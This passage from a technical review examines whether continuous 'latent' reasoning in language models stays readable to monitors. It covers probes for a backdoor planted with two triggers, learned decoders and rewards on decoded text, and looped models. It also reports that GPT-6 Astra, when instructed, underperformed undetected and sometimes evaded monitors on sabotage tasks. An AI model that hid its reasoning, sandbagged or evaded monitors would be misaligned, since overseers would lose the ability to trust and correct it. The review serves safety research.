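All of this concerns models that process ordinary text. Natural language autoencoders need no gold reasoning trace, so they could be useful for continuous thoughts that a model learned from rewards alone. But researchers would probably have to train a new autoencoder on those thoughts, and it isn't obvious what the initial summaries should say. If they summarized the question, the explanations might just repeat it.

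### Detecting a planted intention

Ramjee's probes don't translate continuous thoughts into text. He trained a GPT-2 model with Coconut's curriculum on 12,000 short social scenarios, each with a moral and an immoral line of reasoning. When the prompt contained one trigger, the training example paired immoral reasoning with a moral action. Adding a second trigger made the action immoral too. After training, the model chose a moral action in 91.7 percent of cases with only the first trigger, almost as often as with no trigger. With both triggers, it chose an immoral action in 87.6 percent of cases.

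The probes learned to distinguish thoughts produced with both triggers from thoughts produced with only the release trigger. Ramjee then tested them on prompts without the release trigger, where the model behaved well whether or not it was armed. At the first thought, the probes distinguished armed from unarmed cases with 89.4 percent accuracy. Accuracy fell at every later thought, reaching 58.3 percent at the sixth, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The probes don't need the thoughts to align with the vocabulary, so if reinforcement learning moved the thoughts into new coordinates, new labelled examples would be enough to refit the probes.

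Ramjee interprets the decline as the model planning something harmful and then suppressing it. A simpler explanation is that the probes detect a trace of the arming trigger, which is the only difference between the prompts in both the training pair and the test pair. A trace of one unusual token could easily be strongest in the first thought and fade afterwards. Adding a second rare token that doesn't affect the reasoning would help distinguish these explanations, because a probe for harmful intentions shouldn't react to it.

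The probe would also be too inaccurate for detecting rare events. If one case in 1,000 were armed and the probe's false positive and false negative rates were both 10.6 percent, fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct.

### Giving every thought a step to explain

Training the thoughts to be readable is a more direct approach. SIM-CoT, a 2025 method that builds on Coconut, gives each group of thoughts the text target that Coconut lacks. Zheng and Lee (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, describe how it works and adopt the same idea. A second language model, the decoder, receives only the thoughts that replaced one written step and has to write that step. If $z^{(k)}$ are the thoughts for step $k$ and $r_{k,m}$ is word $m$ of that step, the extra loss is

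$$L_{\text{dec}} = -\sum_k \sum_m \log p_\phi\big(r_{k,m} \mid z^{(k)}, r_{k,<m}\big),$$

where $\phi$ stands for the decoder's weights. With two thoughts per step in Carmen's puzzle, the decoder has to write "10 × 3 = 30" from the first two thoughts and "5 × 8 = 40" from the next two. The gradient continues through the decoder into the thoughts, so the model learns to make them useful to it.

This doesn't guarantee language anchoring. The rotation argument still applies, because the decoder is trained alongside the model and could adapt to rotated thoughts that the logit lens decodes incorrectly. Like other learned translators, the decoder can also do some of the reasoning itself, for example by multiplying a 10 and a 3 encoded in the thoughts.

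The constraint doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. When Zheng and Lee retrained SIM-CoT and Coconut on Llama 3.2 1B, SIM-CoT averaged 43.6 percent on four arithmetic test sets and Coconut averaged 41.7 percent. The SIM-CoT paper had reported a larger gap, 45.8 percent to 41.1 percent.

Zheng and Lee's own method, ATP-Latent, is meant to prepare such thoughts for reinforcement learning. A problem often has several valid solutions, and they argue that imitating only one makes the thoughts too specific. They therefore use a variational autoencoder, which represents each coordinate of a thought as a bell curve instead of a single value. The model outputs the mean and spread of each curve, draws a thought at random, and feeds it back. The decoder has to recover the step despite the randomness, and a weak penalty discourages the curves from becoming very narrow or moving far from zero. Nearby thoughts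 should then have similar meanings, so a small random change should still produce a usable thought. *Latent-GRPO* addresses the risk of unusable thoughts by excluding attempts that never finish.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward depends partly on what the decoder writes:

$$r = (1 + 0.1\,C)\cdot\text{correct} + 0.5\cdot\text{format}.$$

Here "correct" is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and "format" is 1 if the answer follows the required layout. $C$ is the coherence score, the share of decoded equations whose result appears on the left side of a decoded equation or in the final answer. For "10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70", the model uses every result, so $C = 1$. But "10 × 3 = 35, 5 × 8 = 40, 35 + 40 = 70" also gets $C = 1$, because $C$ doesn't depend on whether the arithmetic is right.

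The bonus is at most 0.1, but GRPO can magnify it when every attempt at a problem is correct. GRPO magnifies Ning and colleagues' tiny bonus for short reasoning in the same way.

Reinforcement learning raised ATP-Latent's average accuracy from 45.8 to 47.7 percent. Rewarding only coherence and format, not correct answers, still raised it to 46.7 percent. Before reinforcement learning, decoded solutions were already more coherent on problems the model answered correctly. Coherence is therefore some indication that an answer is right, which makes it less likely that the decoded text is unrelated to how the model reaches its answer.

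Zheng and Lee also decoded thoughts before and after reinforcement learning, which the experiments with ordinary hidden-state recurrence did not do. In their examples, the steps remained readable and became more consistent. Across 64 attempts at the same problem, the later model's decoded solutions also followed a wider variety of valid routes. This shows that reinforcement learning can change latent reasoning without making it unreadable to a trained decoder. But the reward favored consistent text, so the result is only weak evidence about training on answers alone. Zheng and Lee also trained a version without the coherence reward and report that it was less accurate on validation problems. Decoding that version's thoughts would have tested drift much better.

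### Does readability limit exploration?

Zheng and Lee claim that SIM-CoT's step-by-step supervision "sharpens" the space of thoughts and leaves reinforcement learning too little room to explore. If they are right, developers who want readable thoughts would have to give up some of the accuracy that reinforcement learning could later add.

Their evidence comes from applying GRPO to several models, with random noise added to the thoughts. Coconut improved substantially at suitable noise levels, while SIM-CoT showed no stable gain. When they first trained a model with Coconut and then continued with SIM-CoT, reinforcement learning helped again. These are the average accuracies on the four test sets:

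| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 41.7% | 45.5% | 3.8 points |
| Coconut, then SIM-CoT | 46.0% | 47.1% | 1.1 points |
| ATP-Latent | 45.8% | 47.7% | 1.9 points |

Zheng and Lee infer the sharpening from these results rather than measuring it. One could measure it by adding increasing amounts of noise to a thought and recording when the decoded step or the answer changes. A model with sharply defined thoughts may also just need less noise during training.

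Coconut also had more room to improve. It started about four points below the other two models in the table, and even after reinforcement learning its accuracy was lower than their starting accuracy. Between the two models that started at similar levels, ATP-Latent's advantage was only 0.8 points. Removing the bell curves from ATP-Latent reduced its final accuracy by 0.5 points on average and raised it on one test set, so a smoother space appears to contribute little.

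The middle row is the hardest to explain as a simple trade-off, because that model had the same kind of step-level supervision as SIM-CoT yet improved under reinforcement learning. ATP-Latent also has a decoder loss. The problem may therefore be imposing the supervision before the model has learned to use its thoughts, rather than readability itself.

The Coconut run is also one of the better places to look for drift, because the reward acted directly on the thoughts, Zheng and Lee had removed the KL penalty to allow new ways of reasoning, and accuracy rose by nearly four points. They report the model's performance but don't describe what its thoughts contained.

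### Discrete tokens and models that translate themselves

*Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* restricts thoughts to a set of discrete tokens. The method turns written solutions into images and compresses them with an encoder designed for reading documents. It then groups the resulting vectors into about 10,000 clusters and adds a token for each cluster to the model's vocabulary. The model reasons by choosing these tokens, typically six or seven for a grade-school problem. Every token has an ordinary probability, so GRPO needs no added noise, and a monitor can see which tokens the model chose. The tokens aren't words, though, so a separate decoder has to translate them.

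Unlike SIM-CoT's decoder, this one is trained with a stop-gradient, so it adapts to the model's tokens but its errors don't change the model. During reinforcement learning, the decoded text does affect the model through a "process reward". The reasoning model receives extra reward if a frozen language model answers correctly when given the question and the decoded text.

On GSM8K, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a model built on Qwen3-VL-4B from 48.0 to 59.6 percent without the process reward, and to 63.3 percent with it. The process reward added 2.1 points on a harder version of the test and at most 0.4 points on two easier sets. These gains suggest that the process reward helps training, but not that the decoded text accurately describes the model's reasoning, because the frozen model also receives the question and might solve it without the text. Giving the frozen model the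 question with an empty or unrelated text would show how much of the reward depends on the decoded reasoning.

In one of the paper's examples, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, a total of 540 metres. The decoded text correctly calculates 3 × 60 = 180 and 180 × 3 = 540, but gives both results in miles. In another example, the decoder changes Eliza to Ethan and refers to "extra comic pays" instead of overtime. The paper treats these errors as inconsequential because the mathematics is correct, but if the decoder invented the miles, it could also have supplied some of the mathematics.

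In *Think in Latent, Explain in Language*, Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026) train one model to reason in continuous thoughts, answer the question, and translate its thoughts into text without a separate decoder. When translating, the model receives the thoughts but not the question or image, so the thoughts have to contain all the information needed for the explanation.

Their main model answers questions about images with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, using three thoughts trained to represent, in order, a summary of the question, a description of the image, and the reasoning. GPT-4o rated from 1 to 5 how closely the translations matched reference texts. The version that scored best on reasoning got 4.24 for summaries, 3.26 for descriptions and 3.42 for reasoning. An earlier method with separate, larger decoders scored 4.1, 2.7 and 3.2. The fixed order may help, since the translator can learn what kind of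 text belongs to each position, much as the tuned lenses fitted to CODI's thoughts learned which outputs usually appear at each position.

To test faithfulness, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o rate from 0 to 1 how well each translation agreed with the model's final answer. The same version averaged 0.53 when the answer was correct and 0.24 when it was wrong. They take the gap as a sign that the text reflects genuine reasoning. But a faithful translation of a failed attempt should contain the mistake and agree with the wrong answer. We would expect low agreement on wrong answers if the translator often wrote sensible reasoning that the model had not followed.

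Zhao and colleagues give an example of this from a text-only problem. Tom sails at 10 miles per hour from 1 to 4 PM and returns at 6 miles per hour. The translation is correct: 4 − 1 = 3, 3 × 10 = 30, 30 ÷ 6 = 5. But the model's answer is 2. They accept that the model didn't reach its answer through the steps in the translation. The thoughts may have stored the numbers in the question, with the model doing the calculation only when it wrote the translation. The training loss allows this because it compares only the finished text with the reference solution.

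### When decoded text becomes part of the reward

Rewarding the decoded text could make this problem worse. Suppose a thought has three coordinates. The model uses the first two to reach its answer, and the decoder relies on the third. Training could then improve the explanation by changing only the third coordinate, without changing the reasoning behind the answer. ATP-Latent's coherence reward and the process reward for discrete tokens would both reinforce this change, because neither measures whether the decoded text describes the computation or is only a plausible account stored alongside it.

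Even an accurate description of a thought leaves out the computation that produced it. *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, a LessWrong post, proposes an autoencoder that would explain how several layers change their input, rather than describe a single hidden state. Such an explanation is closer to what monitoring requires, but the post presents the method as work in progress.

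Natural language autoencoders are the only readers discussed here that are supported by intervention experiments, and those experiments used ordinary text. Ramjee reports detection but no interventions. Zheng and Lee evaluate only accuracy, coherence and decoded examples, and the main experiments on discrete tokens evaluate only accuracy and examples. Zhao and colleagues argue that existing faithfulness tests, which edit a written chain of thought or bias the prompt, have no direct counterpart for continuous thoughts. But patching is fairly close, and Cywinski and colleagues had already used it on CODI.

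The crossword swap in Carmen's puzzle could also test a decoder. If a researcher inserts the first step's thoughts from the version with 2 crosswords into the run with 3, the decoder should write "10 × 2 = 20" and the answer should change from 70 to 60. If only the text changes, the decoder is reading something the model doesn't use, and it is missing something that matters if only the answer changes. With discrete tokens, the researcher would only have to replace one token. Running the test before and after training with a reward on decoded text would show whether the text had become a more accurate description of the computation or only a more convincing one.

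## Latent reasoning learned with less help from written language

Nearly all the readable thoughts described so far came from models that had learned from written solutions, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe suspect that this is why the logit lens worked on them. The solutions may have taught the models which intermediate results to represent. Pretraining on ordinary text may also have made the thoughts readable, by teaching the models to turn every hidden state into a word. Models that lack one of these influences help to tell their effects apart. The evidence so far suggests that pretraining pushes a model towards representing one word at a time, while intermediate steps become readable mainly when training sets targets for them.

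### One word or several at once

*The Illusion of Superposition* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) tests whether hidden states encode several possible continuations at once. It compares a model that uses soft thinking without extra training, a pretrained model fine-tuned with Coconut's curriculum, and small models trained from scratch with a version of Coconut.

The soft thinking experiment used QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. At every fiftieth step, it compared the hidden states after a vocabulary mixture with those after the mixture's top token alone. Their average cosine similarity was 0.996, and the logit lens gave almost identical readings in the middle layers. This may be because the mixtures were already close to single tokens. Their average entropy was 0.18 nats, about the same as for a mixture of 96 percent one token and 4 percent another.

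Rizvi-Martel and colleagues fed artificial, equally weighted mixtures of tokens into Qwen2-1.5B. However many tokens they mixed, the lens readout narrowed to very few words in the last layers. In the same network with random weights, the readout stayed spread across many words. The researchers conclude that next-word pretraining trains a model to commit to one token.

That would help explain why the models of Butt and colleagues performed just as well when they went back to reasoning in words. But a network with random weights has never learned to predict anything, so its predictions would be uncertain for any input. A confident reading also doesn't mean that the other candidate tokens are gone from the vector, since lengthening a vector makes the lens's reading more confident without changing the proportions of the tokens in it.

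The fine-tuned model was the smallest GPT-2, trained on ProsQA. At each thought, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues measured how much of the lens's probability went to the correct next category, to wrong neighbours, to the final answer, and to everything else. The final answer had the largest share from the first thought. In a model that reasons in writing, the correct next category had the largest share until the last step, when the final answer overtook it. The fine-tuned model's thoughts are readable, but they repeat an answer the model already has. It scored 99.0 percent with six thoughts and 96.6 percent with none, much as Dilgren and Wiegreffe found.

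The models trained from scratch had never processed English. Their vocabulary had 40 symbols, and their task was a simplified ProsQA in which they produced the $i$-th node of the path after $i$ thoughts. They never saw a whole written solution, but they were given a target at every step. In a two-layer model, the lens ranked the correct next node first at the intermediate thoughts and also gave considerable probability to the wrong neighbours. A model that had first learned to write out the path showed a similar pattern.

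Thoughts can therefore align with a model's vocabulary without any pretraining on natural language. This is less surprising given that the model was trained to predict each node directly after the corresponding thought. A better test of supervision would be a model trained from scratch on final answers alone. The closest example is Liang and Pan's answer-only version of CODI, in which the intermediate state no longer appeared reliably.

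Rizvi-Martel and colleagues count the spread of probability over neighbours as superposition, since their definition covers any state that encodes a distribution over candidates. But a model that is only uncertain which neighbour is right would show the same spread as one that follows several paths. To help distinguish the two, one could erase the second most likely neighbour from a thought and check whether later steps change.

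They also trained deeper models from scratch:

| Layers | Accuracy without thoughts | Accuracy with thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.8% | 94.5% |
| 4 | 16.0% | 96.2% |
| 8 | 62.8% | 80.7% |
| 12 | 63.0% | 61.6% |

In the two deepest models, the lens mostly showed nodes that were neither the answer nor a possible next step. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conclude that models with too much capacity learn shortcuts.

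The scores without thoughts are weak evidence for this. If the simplified puzzle still offers two candidate answers, as ProsQA does, guessing would score 50 percent. Scores of 14 and 16 percent then suggest that the shallow models often produced a node that was neither candidate, perhaps because they relied on the number of thoughts to determine which node to produce. The deeper models' 63 percent would be only modestly better than guessing, so it is weak evidence of a shortcut, and those models may have trained badly.

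### Repeating layers within one position

In Coconut, each thought occupies its own position in the sequence, and many thoughts can come before the next word. With recurrent depth, also called looping, the model instead runs some of its layers several times at the same position and then has to produce a token. Astral Codex Ten, a blog, gives the example of a four-layer network that processes a word in the order 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, so the word passes through eight layers while the network stores the weights of only four.

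Huginn-3.5B is an open model of this type. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought*, describe its eight blocks: two that prepare the input (the prelude), four that form the loop, and two that turn the result into a word (the coda). If $p$ is the prelude's output, pass $k$ of the loop computes

$$s^{(k)} = R_4(R_3(R_2(R_1(p,\, s^{(k-1)})))),$$

starting from random numbers. With $r$ passes, a word goes through $2 + 4r + 2$ blocks, which makes 68 for the 16 passes that Lu and colleagues used. Huginn learned to predict text, and no curriculum trained its passes to replace written steps.

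Lu and colleagues gave Huginn problems such as $(9 + 8) \times 2$ and told it to answer immediately. They decoded every block's output with the logit lens and also with a "coda lens", which runs the state through the two coda blocks before applying the output matrix. These are examples of the top five tokens:

| Output of | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| Loop block 1 | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa |
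| Loop block 4 | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

Each row shows one hidden state decoded in two ways. The output of block 4 looks like nonsense through one lens and arithmetic through the other. This resembles the situation in the rotation argument, and ordinary pretraining was enough to produce it. The mismatch may arise because two more blocks separate the loop from the output matrix, so block 4 never has to produce vectors that the matrix can decode directly. Lu and colleagues suggest that block 4's output differs from that of the other blocks because it has to work as input to both the next pass and the coda.

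When applied to block 4 after pass $k$, the coda lens computes what the model would write if the loop stopped there. It therefore shows how the answer develops, but may miss an intermediate result that the model would not write.

To look for such results, Lu and colleagues selected 67 problems that Huginn solved and that had different single digits as their intermediate and final results. For $2 \times 3 + 1$, step-by-step reasoning should move the 6 up the list before the 7. Instead, both rose quickly in the early passes, and on average the final answer stayed ahead. In most examples, the two swapped places around the sixth pass. Lu and colleagues think this could mean that the model re-evaluates its answer, but they left the question for later work.

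The baseline was the word "the", which is too easy to beat. Once a model predicts that a digit comes next, all ten digits score higher, whether or not it has computed them. An unrelated digit would have been a fairer comparison.

There may also have been little step-by-step reasoning to find in Huginn. The model solved only 19 percent of the full set of arithmetic problems. On GSM8K, its accuracy without written reasoning rose from 3.1 percent with 4 passes to 4.9 percent with 32, then levelled off. With written reasoning, it scored 24.9 or 38.1 percent, depending on how strictly the answers were marked.

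BlueDot Impact's *Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*, a 30-hour student project, reached a more hopeful conclusion with a similar coda lens. When the model added 732 and 359, the third digit of the answer changed from an incorrect 0 to the correct 9 between passes 22 and 23. This is useful evidence that extra passes can correct an answer, but it doesn't show the steps behind the correction. The project included no interventions.

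### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

Recurrent depth became a public controversy in September 2026, when The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* that OpenAI had used it in GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) says the claim came from one anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development. If the claim is right, Astra can do more of its reasoning between written tokens.

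Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of computation in the company's current models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". As Hashim points out, he did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki promised more details of the architecture later. A week after the first report, *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) still described the architecture as rumoured. By October, Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* treated recurrent depth as established, but it still relied on Pachocki's September statement for the amount of looping.

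That statement matters because Korbak and colleagues' case for monitoring depends on limited depth. According to Astral Codex Ten, looping a network to twice its depth is no worse for monitoring than building one with twice as many layers, which developers could always have done. On this view, the danger comes from looping much further. Huginn's 16 passes multiply its depth by more than eight, so its results are weak evidence about a model with the modest looping that Pachocki describes. Outsiders can't convert his ratio into a number of layers because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth.

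OpenAI has been more explicit about monitoring. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model's monitorability "has decreased relative to GPT‑5.6 Sol", the previous model. Astra has more control than Sol over its written chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform undetected, and it sometimes got past monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text, and reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. The overview doesn't mention recurrent depth.

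The link between looping and the decline is therefore an inference by commentators. Understanding AI considers looping a likely cause, but adds that more capable models may naturally write less. It cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of solving a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model. At that ratio, if the other model solved 20 percent of such tasks, Astra would solve about 68 percent.

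Shorter reasoning probably isn't the whole explanation. Astra's system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports that Astra was less monitorable than Sol "across most output token lengths". However, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety group Redwood Research, said he didn't know whether the technique had made Astra much harder to monitor, according to it-daily's *New Reasoning Technique in OpenAI’s Astra Model Alarms AI Safety Experts*. He worried that OpenAI could now increase the looping. Kahn found that several other experts shared this worry about precedent.

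In November, Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quoted OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

### Why reinforcement learning remains untested here

Too much else changed between Sol and Astra to attribute Astra's decline to reinforcement learning. OpenAI describes alignment changes ranging from the pretraining data to the grading used in reinforcement learning. Astra is also more capable and probably has a different architecture. OpenAI's tests measure what a monitor can learn from written text, not language anchoring. The text could become less revealing even if the hidden states still lined up with words exactly as before.

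Huginn differs from CODI in size, training, and where the recurrence takes place. The superposition study is better controlled, but its two-layer model differs from the fine-tuned GPT-2 in depth, vocabulary, and training targets as well as pretraining. When both models had 12 layers, the pretrained model's thoughts showed the answer, while those of the model trained from scratch mostly showed irrelevant nodes. This is consistent with the idea that pretraining helps anchor thoughts, though the model trained from scratch also solved far fewer problems. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues did not examine models whose thoughts were trained with reinforcement learning, and they list Butt and colleagues' models as a subject for future work.

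A looped model would be convenient for the missing comparison. Researchers could save a copy of its coda before reinforcement learning, then use both the saved coda and the current one to decode the trained model's intermediate passes. If only the saved coda failed, the states would have moved into new coordinates that the current coda could still decode.
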